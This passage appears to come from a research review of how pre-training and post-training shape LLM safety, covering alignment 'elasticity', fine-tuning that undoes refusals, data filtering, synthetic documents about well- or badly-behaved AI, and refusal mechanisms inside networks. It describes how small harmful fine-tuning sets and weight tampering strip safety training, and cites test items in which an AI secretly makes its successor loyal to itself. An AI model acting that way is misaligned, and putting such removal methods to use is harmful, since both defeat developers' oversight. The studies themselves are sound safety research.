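Harmful behaviour might return quickly because the model tends to revert to its pre-trained state. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it moves back towards that distribution when later training works against the alignment.

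Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a compressor. Encoding a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means shorter files. Ji and colleagues imagine one model compressing all its training datasets together. The combined probability of any sequence is then an average weighted by dataset size,

p = Σ |Dᵢ| pᵢ / Σ |Dᵢ|,

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and pᵢ is the sequence's probability in it. Pre-training data dominates this average, so the combined distribution lies very close to the pre-training distribution, and adding a small new dataset barely affects that fit. The alignment data has far less weight. According to their theorem, the model's fit to it changes faster by a factor of roughly k, the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data. With a trillion tokens of pre-training text and 100 million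 tokens of alignment data, k would be 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end: the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a weak one, and a larger dataset acts as a stiffer spring.

The theorem describes a model trained on all the data at once, whereas developers fine-tune in sequence, on the new data alone. In joint training, adding a thousand examples to a trillion tokens would hardly change the model, yet fine-tuning on a thousand examples can undo its safety training. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why safety disappears so quickly in practice. It also assumes that the data follows a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

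To test resistance, the team saved three successive checkpoints during SFT, then trained each on answers from the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and many were tiny. A lower loss can also mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers were easier to predict. All three checkpoints had already received some fine-tuning, so none represents the pre-trained state.

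To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pre-training, and then the decline slowed. They interpret the slowdown as the model approaching its pre-trained distribution. But unsafe examples would push a model in that direction even without elasticity, and a safer model has further to fall. The strongest support for rebound is that the models that started safest ended up least safe, because having further to fall would not explain that result.

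Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound effect that requires no special pull from pre-training. SFT makes the training example more likely and the model's own current predictions less likely. If a model almost always refuses, refusals are most of what it has to lose. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and no influence between different tokens, the rebound force on safety is

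−a Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) Σ qⱼ².

Here a is the probability of a safe response, pᵢ is the share of each response among the safe ones, and qⱼ is the share of each among the unsafe ones. Suppose a model responds safely 95% of the time. If it always uses the same refusal, the first term is −0.95. If it divides its refusals equally among ten wordings, the first term is −0.095. Pre-training data does not appear in the formula and matters only through its effect on the model's current predictions.

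Huang and colleagues took base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and taught them to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten sentences, varied responses, or responses in ten styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models with narrower refusal training lost it faster during later fine-tuning, even when the later data was Alpaca, a general instruction set unrelated to safety. However, the researchers had already used Alpaca to teach the base models to follow instructions before safety training, so reusing it makes the test less neutral.

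They also found that reversal works in both directions, since a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the bad behaviour from models trained on harmful advice. This is consistent with elasticity, because the pre-trained models seldom gave harmful advice, but it means that models do not revert specifically towards harm. Ji and colleagues found that models reverted faster after deeper alignment, whereas Huang and colleagues saw rapid reversion however long the first stage of training had lasted. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts Ji and colleagues' view and extends elasticity to individual training examples, proposing that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions trigger the most reversion.

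### Old behaviour returning or new behaviour being learned

A model that loses its safe behaviour can still retain some effects of safety training. Huang and colleagues tested this by aligning models, then reversing the alignment until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value. They measured how well the models still predicted the safe responses from the first stage. In one set of Gemma-2-2B runs, the typical probability per token was 25% in the original model and 35% in a model that had gone through 1,024 steps of safety training and then lost its safety. Memorised wording may explain part of this difference, because the test used the safety training examples themselves. Still, models with longer initial safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster, so some useful effect of the earlier training remained.

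*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also suggests that fine-tuning displaces safety training without erasing it. The paper compares the loss landscape (how the loss changes as the parameters move) before and after fine-tuning on other tasks. The correlation between the two landscapes stayed above 0.77 for harmful content but was low for task data and general text.

Other results clearly involve new learning. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on harmful advice made models behave worse than they had before any safety training, so the change cannot be a return to their earlier behaviour. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that even harmless-looking data can teach a model to suppress refusals in general.

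Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate, in one case, of how much earlier harmful training contributed to unsafe behaviour. After training on 200 new harmful examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with the earlier training had an attack success rate of 44.8%, compared with 32.9% for the copy without it. The earlier training therefore accounts for only about 12 of the 45 percentage points. The other 33 could reflect pre-training, the 200 new examples, or both. The experiment can't separate these sources because both copies had the same pre-training.

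Tampering results also do not establish whether unsafe behaviour came from pre-training or from alignment data. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found in *TAMPERBENCH* that all 21 open-weight models they tested became much less safe when someone could modify their weights or internal representations, but this would happen in either case.

The most plausible explanation is that later fine-tuning teaches the model to stop refusing, and the model then draws on knowledge it already had. This fits the distinction between disposition and capability, and it explains how a few hundred examples can produce harmful answers on topics they never covered. A direct test would give the same safety training and later fine-tuning to models that differ only in their pre-training data, with one trained on safer text. If harmful answers came back just as quickly in that model, the later examples would be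 the main source, while a slower return would suggest that pre-training contributed.

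## Experiments that change the pre-training data

The most direct way to test whether pre-training causes a behaviour is to change the pre-training data, keep all later training the same, and compare the finished models. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the data is the cause. Comparing a finished model with its own base cannot establish this, because both learned from the same corpus. The experiments with planted behaviours used this design, but most of those behaviours were artificial. Other researchers have changed text of the kind real corpora contain, such as discussion of AI systems, dangerous scientific knowledge and harmful material in general.

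Even this design measures the effect of only one change to the corpus under one post-training recipe. Heavier safety training might erase the effect, and different alignment data might reverse it.

### Text about how AI systems behave

A model playing an AI assistant may behave like the AI systems described in its training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first model was trained on the ordinary corpus. The second was trained on the corpus without documents that discuss AI or depict hostile non-human intelligences, which made up about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act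 well (for one model) or badly (for the other). All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO.

The team used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 test questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, a model designing its successor can follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option on the 2,671 questions, after a prompt telling them they were an AI. It also includes models that were trained on the synthetic documents only late in training.

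| Change to the pre-training data | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Well-behaved AI, added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Well-behaved AI, mid-training only | 6% | 20% |
| Well-behaved AI, final 1 billion tokens only | 1% | 14% |
| Badly behaved AI, added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI, mid-training only | 67% | 47% |
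| Badly behaved AI, final 1 billion tokens only | 74% | 48% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training made the base model choose the misaligned option 36 percentage points less often, and a gap of 29 points remained after post-training. On questions without matching documents, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 39% of the time with the ordinary corpus and 10% with the added documents, so the added documents had taught it more than the right answers to particular scenarios. However, these questions share a format and a theme with the questions that did have matching documents, so they are still close to the training documents.

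The 45% baseline may reflect indecision as much as any tendency to misbehave. The team averaged results over both orders of the two options, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The baseline model, trained on the ordinary corpus, also had the strongest bias towards one position. But guessing cannot explain the 74% and 1% at the extremes, so the added documents did shift the models' choices in both directions.

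Including documents about badly behaved AI throughout pre-training made the base model behave slightly worse than one trained on the ordinary corpus, but the finished model behaved considerably better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. When the same kind of document appeared only late in training, the finished model behaved worse than the ordinary one. A base model's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to how its pre-training data will affect the finished model, since anyone comparing only the base models would have expected both finished models to be worse.

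Adding the documents about well-behaved AI late in training also worked well. A final phase of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, brought the finished model to 14%, compared with 12% for a model trained on about ten times as much synthetic text spread throughout training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model. But this result also complicates stage attribution, because a large "pre-training effect" may come from text in the last 1% of base training.

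The effects may have survived partly because post-training hardly addressed the behaviour being tested. Its safety data concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, whereas the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues attribute the slight rise from 9% to 12% in the model that had read about well-behaved AI to this mismatch. Behaviour changes least where the alignment data provides little reward signal, as the theory of KL-penalised training predicts.

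The gains were smaller on other measures. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and the documents barely changed the five standard personality traits at any stage. Fiction about virtuous AI companions helped much less than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, perhaps because most of the text in a story is plot and scenery. The models with added documents about well-behaved AI also scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability tests.

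Two further experiments bear on whether models revert to their pre-trained behaviour. In the first, the team fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The models generally stayed where post-training had left them, whereas elasticity would predict a drift back towards the base models' rates. In the second, the team fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Every model then misbehaved well beyond the topic it was trained on, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment, and no version of the pre-training data gave consistent protection.

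The second experiment comes close to the direct test that the elasticity studies lacked. The similar outcomes suggest that the later examples mostly determined the models' behaviour. But the four corpora differed only in what they contained about AI, so all the models were trained on much the same general information about harmful subjects.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data to try to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They used a public set of multiple-choice questions as a relatively harmless proxy for that knowledge. Their filter searched every document for listed terms. The strict version discarded any document that contained at least two, which removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents. A milder version passed flagged mid-training documents to a small classifier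 and restored those it judged safe. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

One study trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, either unfiltered or filtered to remove dangerous subjects. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge. On the dangerous subjects, the models trained on filtered text scored at chance when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. This stricter format was necessary because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test.

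The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, to the unfiltered model. It suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles, the suppressed knowledge soon came back, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the filtered subjects, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Two models can therefore have similarly low scores on a knowledge test even though one still has the knowledge and the other never acquired it.

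This result supports the view that a few hundred harmful examples undo safety training by making knowledge the model already has accessible, since so few examples could not teach it a whole scientific field. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not test refusals directly. Their models had no instruction training, so the experiment shows how filtering affects knowledge but not how it would affect a chatbot's willingness to help with a harmful request.

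Filtering also leaves a model able to use information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could obtain the missing facts in the same way. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A newer approach keeps the knowledge in the model and controls access to it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), from Anthropic, studies how to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, to modules that a developer can switch off.

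### Why filtering works better on knowledge than on dispositions

Filtering almost eliminated the targeted biology knowledge, whereas removing discussion of AI only reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples reduced them far more. Two earlier studies had also found that models trained without toxic or harmful text, and then safety-trained, were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they appear in a small share of documents, but that a model needs no such facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request, and can pick up those tendencies from almost any text about people.

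This remains a hypothesis, because the two kinds of experiment differ in too many other ways to confirm it. But it fits the results better than a general rule that harmful data is bad for safety, or that models need harmful data to learn what to avoid. It also suggests that researchers who suspect a dangerous fact came from pre-training can test this by removing the relevant documents and retraining. For a suspected disposition, removing documents may change little, and researchers may learn more by adding text that depicts the opposite behaviour.

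Even for harmful knowledge, the documents a model learns it from may not look harmful. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial medical world in which compounds lead to safe or unsafe outcomes. Stating that a compound has a dangerous side effect counts as harmless there, since patients need to know. Text is harmful only if it starts from a dangerous outcome and names a compound that would cause it. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens and then taught them to refuse harmful requests.

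Filtering out all the harmful text did not prevent harmful answers. Given the first word of the response, the filtered model answered 31% of the test requests harmfully, and 43% after further training on harmless data. It had learned to give these answers from legitimate medical warnings that remained in the corpus. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. A search of the filtered corpus for the source of a harmful answer would find only the medical warnings, but the behaviour would still have come from pre-training, in the sense that a model trained without those warnings would not have produced it.

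The artificial world makes the inference unusually easy because the same simple rule can reverse every fact. Real chemistry and medicine are less regular, and the experiment does not show how often models make such inferences from ordinary text.

### Practising safety judgments during pre-training

If safe text can produce unsafe behaviour, a developer might instead use pre-training to teach a model to notice when its own output becomes harmful. In Li and colleagues' method, a small classifier labels each passage of up to about 100 words in the corpus as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. The researchers insert the label after the passage and, if the passage is unsafe, end the document there. The model therefore learns to predict these labels along with ordinary text. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished model regularly labels its own response and can stop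 if the label is unsafe.

To isolate the contribution of pre-training, the team compared this model with one trained on the verdicts only in post-training. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Adding the verdicts to pre-training raised unsafe recall, the share of unsafe responses that a model correctly labels unsafe, from 80.4% to 91.2%. It also slightly increased false alarms, and the share of "unsafe" labels that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%.

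Learning to produce the verdicts during pre-training also made the behaviour more durable, which is consistent with elasticity. Both models kept producing verdicts through later training on harmless mathematics problems. When the later data was harmful, the model that had learned the verdicts only in post-training soon stopped producing them, while the other mostly continued.

That durability depended on two measures that a provider would have to take. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the new data and changed the chat format so that every response began with a verdict. Removing both measures raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. An open-weight model would not have this protection, because its users control both the data and the format.

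The model that practised in both stages saw far more verdicts in total, so its advantage could come from their number and variety rather than from seeing some of them during pre-training. Among models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those that practised only in post-training improved quickly with size but never caught up with those that practised in both stages. Larger models may therefore need less practice during pre-training.

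### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the interventions began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the interventions from the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, each model was trained only on text rated as safe. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout. The interventions included rewriting harmful documents to explain why their content was dangerous, and turning the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. One set of models also received tags marking unsafe text.

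Under standard decoding, in which the model samples from its ten most probable next tokens, starting at 20% or 60% usually produced the safest base and instruction-tuned models. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on mathematics problems, starting at around 20% gave the best results. With a decoding method that uses the tags to avoid unsafe continuations, starting at 0% worked best. Under standard decoding, timing made no clear difference against prompts optimised to break the model's refusals.

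Training only on safe text failed, which fits the other evidence that filtering does little for dispositions. The best time to introduce safety material is harder to establish, because a model that starts earlier also sees more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not always give a safer model. This rules out quantity as the only explanation if more is always better, but safety could instead peak at an intermediate amount. Separating the effects of timing and quantity would require giving every model the same amount of safety material at different times. The reported error ranges reflect variation across repeated samples of answers, not across repeated pre-training runs.

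Tice and colleagues found that inserting safety material late worked nearly as well as inserting it throughout. Neither study supports a rule that safety material must be present from the first token.

### Larger models and heavier post-training

All these models are small by current standards, and most had simple post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested Tice and colleagues' documents in a more realistic pipeline. The researchers took a pre-trained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained it on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, the same amount about badly behaved AI, or neither. All three versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

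On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models differed in the expected order, but by less than in the original study. On most tests of chat behaviour, though, the model trained on documents about bad AI scored about as well as the one trained on documents about good AI, and it scored better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable. The documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less, and further reinforcement learning mattered more on those tests.

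OpenAI added the documents in a single late phase with no other text mixed in, so earlier or more varied material might still have a stronger effect. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that the 29-point gap in a 6.9-billion-parameter model would appear in a frontier agent's behaviour.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training data as well, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which both criteria led to the same choice. On new cases where the criteria conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

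The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the rules and, when asked, endorsed them about as often as before, so an evaluation that relied on conversation would have missed the change in behaviour. The effect of reading about the charter also depended on the type of post-training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, it raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

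These results show that the effect of earlier text can depend on a tiny part of the later data. A few per cent of mislabelled pairs in a preference set could have a similar influence, although Baines and colleagues tested an artificial task and usually trained only one model per condition.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models then given identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic documents to improve Claude's behaviour. Training text used before fine-tuning seems to matter most when the fine-tuning examples are compatible with several motives and do not favour the wrong one.

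Repeating the full design at frontier scale would be expensive. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, for each model and could not afford repeated runs to measure chance variation. At the same hourly rate, training Olmo 3's larger model for 47 days on 1,024 GPUs would cost about $2 million. Comparing two corpora with five runs each would cost about $20 million, and the largest commercial models need far more compute than Olmo 3. Starting from an existing base model and changing only the last phase of its training is much cheaper, as the OpenAI experiments show, but this cannot isolate the effect of the trillions of tokens used earlier in training.

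## What changes inside the network when a model is made safe

Developers often publish the weights of both a base model and the finished model trained from it. This lets researchers who cannot afford to repeat pre-training compare the two models' internals and see which components post-training changed.

### The relevant parts of a network

A language model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token position, and every layer adds to it twice. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. First, attention adds information gathered from earlier positions, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect the whole request. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately and adds its output. If x is the vector entering a layer, a the attention update and m the MLP update, the vector leaving the layer is x + a + m. After the last layer, the model converts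 the vector into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors, for example to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably detect whether a request is in French, even if the language has no effect on whether the model refuses.

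Researchers find a direction associated with refusal by averaging the model's activation vectors for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding this difference to the residual stream can make a chatbot refuse a harmless request. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides because the intervention changes what the model does.

### Early studies of DPO and safety fine-tuning

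Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with no chat training. They trained a probe on toxic comments and searched the MLP layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one neuron's output vector from the residual stream lowered the toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text lowered the score to 0.208.

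Yet DPO had hardly changed the toxic neurons. It had made small changes across earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates those neurons. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic output without removing it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, revised part of this account. In four models, the researchers set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons, though nearly half of those shifts pushed towards toxicity. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. The toxic neurons remain after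 DPO, but quieting them explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined refusals, which neither study discussed above involved. It used an artificial language where each input combines a task with an object, and safety depends on the combination. For example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both safe. The researchers first trained small models to follow instructions. They then trained them to answer unsafe combinations with a special "null" token, using SFT, DPO or an unlearning method that also makes the unsafe answer less likely.

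Safety training changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, so the layer's output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. Jain and colleagues found that ΔWx was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones, and that it pointed mostly in directions that W could barely produce. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the later layers, and the gap was wider after DPO or unlearning than after SFT. Scaling ΔW beyond its trained size made the SFT model more robust and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

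The model still carried out the task in some disguised unsafe inputs, as it had before safety training. The internal vectors for these inputs resembled those for safe inputs, so ΔW, the weight change from safety training, had little effect on them. Retained unsafe behaviour would look like this inside a network, with the old computation intact and a correction that fails to activate.

Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed similar clusters. However, those comparisons were between base and chat versions, so they include the effects of all of Meta's post-training, and only the small-model comparisons isolate the effects of safety fine-tuning.

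### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but answers anyway. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured detection and refusal separately in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

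Probes trained on the base models' attention and MLP updates could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, especially when trained on attention updates in early layers. Post-training did not systematically improve the probes' accuracy, so the models had learned to represent this distinction before post-training began.

For the second step, the researchers converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities at every layer, as if the network ended there. They then computed

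refusal score = log(R/C),

where R is the total probability of a chosen set of refusal words and C is the total for a set of compliance words. Suppose an MLP update changes R from 20% to 40% and C from 40% to 20%. The score rises from −0.69 to 0.69, a gain of 1.39. If the same update adds 0.20 on harmless requests, its harm-selective contribution is 1.19. Weng and colleagues call this contribution "refusal writing".

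Post-training increased the total harm-selective contribution of the MLP layers in all 18 pairs and of the attention layers in 12. To check whether the layers were simply promoting all words more strongly, the researchers compared refusal words with 16 matched sets of control words. A specificity of 1 means a layer type promotes refusal words no more than the controls.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
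|---|---|---|
| MLP specificity for refusal words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention specificity for refusal words | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| MLP push against refusal, relative to push towards it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Share of MLP push towards refusal in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

The researchers measured the instruction-tuned models just before the answer in a chat template, but measured the base models at the end of the plain input, so some of the contrast could come from the format. When they gave both models in six pairs the same input and measured them at the same position, the MLP contribution still increased in every pair, but its distribution across layers varied. The increase in strength is therefore better established than the shift to late layers.

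Other tests suggest that recognition feeds into refusal. Altering early attention updates shifted the final balance between refusal and compliance words, and restoring the later MLP updates to their original values undid much of that shift. But recognition does not guarantee refusal. For some disguised requests, harmfulness was still fairly readable in the attention updates, yet the MLP layers pushed only weakly towards refusal and the models often complied.

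In six models that reason before answering, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs promoted refusal only weakly until just before the answer. This fits Young's argument that safety training acts where a response becomes harmful or harmless. The timing may also partly reflect how this effect was measured, since refusal words are most likely to appear where a refusal would begin.

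Post-training seems to strengthen the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A model that gives a harmful answer may still have recognised the harm, so a probe that detects this recognition doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

### How the training method affects refusal

Post-training preserves some internal structure much better than it preserves the refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) swapped internal vectors between true and false statements to find where models process simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the maps for base and post-trained models correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, while the reverse often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.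 The study did not test harmful knowledge, but the result makes it plausible that such knowledge also survives.

The direction associated with truthfulness was also similar before and after post-training, but the refusal direction was very different. Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's refusal direction could make later models refuse harmless requests. It made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse in only 8% of cases, while that model's own direction did so in 100%. Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction transfers poorly, but it worked in 85% of cases in another model that had received only SFT. How much of the base model's refusal mechanism survives may depend on how the model is post-trained.

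*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this by comparing three kinds of safety training on three base models: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reasoned about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen reference model. Each cell below shows the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised ones, followed by the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

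| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. The components with the greatest effect also differed. In Llama, the most influential component after SFT was an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP layer, and after ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. MLP layers therefore tend to dominate across models in Weng and colleagues' results, but individual training runs can differ.

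Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method, but the data also varied. The SFT runs used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO runs used 11,179 prompts drawn from the safety data. Training with reasoning also adds text that is absent from the other methods' training data. The experiment shows that different training recipes produce different internal mechanisms for refusal, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the examples.

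### Whether safety occupies a separate region

If safety depended on a separate part of the network, developers could protect that part during later training, and researchers could check whether a training stage had altered it. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers.

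The updates from harmful training lay no more in the alignment directions than the updates from mathematics training did. When the researchers kept only the part of each update that lay in the alignment directions, the mathematics training improved accuracy more, and the harmful training did more damage, than when they used an equal number of random directions. The alignment directions seem to strongly affect behaviour of any kind. In another experiment, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Removing the alignment directions from the resulting update made the model less harmful but also lowered its mathematics scores.

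Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping patterns of internal activity. This is compatible with successful probes, because a probe needs only one direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Their tests cover only linear regions, so they do not rule out a more complicated separation.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They searched three base models for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. The circuits they found contained less than 1% of the models' parameters and refused every harmful request in a held-out test set. The full base models refused 16% to 48% of the same requests, and further tests confirmed that those refusals depended on the circuits.

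But a circuit that refused every prompt, harmful or not, would also score 100% on that test. The search also chose neurons by optimising on examples of refusals, which is a form of training and may have made refusal stronger than in the original network. The attention layers remained intact, so the selected neurons did not have to recognise harm by themselves.

Separate searches at the same checkpoint found different circuits, whose neurons overlapped by only 26% on average. During safety training of Llama-3-8B, the circuit gradually changed until its overlap with the base model's circuit was about 60%. Yu and colleagues then restricted safety training to the neurons in a circuit and compared this with training an equal number of random neurons. Averaged over four runs, training the circuit reduced Llama's attack success rate from 50% to 5.5%, and training random neurons reduced it to 20%.

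These studies suggest that some small sets of neurons are especially useful for refusal, but that many different sets can produce refusals. Finding a refusal circuit in a finished model therefore does not show that safety training created it, or that the model has no other way to refuse.

### Refusals in base models

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so a refusal doesn't necessarily come from safety training. How often they refuse depends heavily on the prompt. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) started an Olmo base model's responses with different short openings. One apologetic opening made the model refuse even harmless requests, such as how to stop a Python process. With the opening "Okay", the rate of harmful answers was 42.4% or 0.2%, depending on the punctuation and line breaks around the word. A single refusal rate is therefore weak evidence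 of a base model's general disposition.

One explanation for these refusals is that developers filter their pre-training data. Google, for example, removed some unsafe text from the corpus for Gemma 2, which may have increased the share of refusals in the remaining text. But Sam and colleagues' results suggest that filtering alone is not enough to explain the refusals, since their base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four.

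Chatbot text in the corpus is another possible source of refusals. Web pages collected since the release of ChatGPT contain many of its refusals, and Qwen2's developers deliberately added instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Chatbot text cannot explain every case either, because the first LLaMA model, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refuses many harmful requests, although often by bluntly saying that it does not understand or cannot help. It may have learned to refuse from ordinary writing, such as the forum threads in the earlier example of a fraudulent email.

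These explanations can all be true at once, and examining the network cannot show how much each contributes. A refusal direction looks the same whether it came from forum arguments, ChatGPT transcripts or instruction data. The DANGERLENS experiments could link internal traces to earlier harmful training only because the researchers had controlled which copy of the model received that training.

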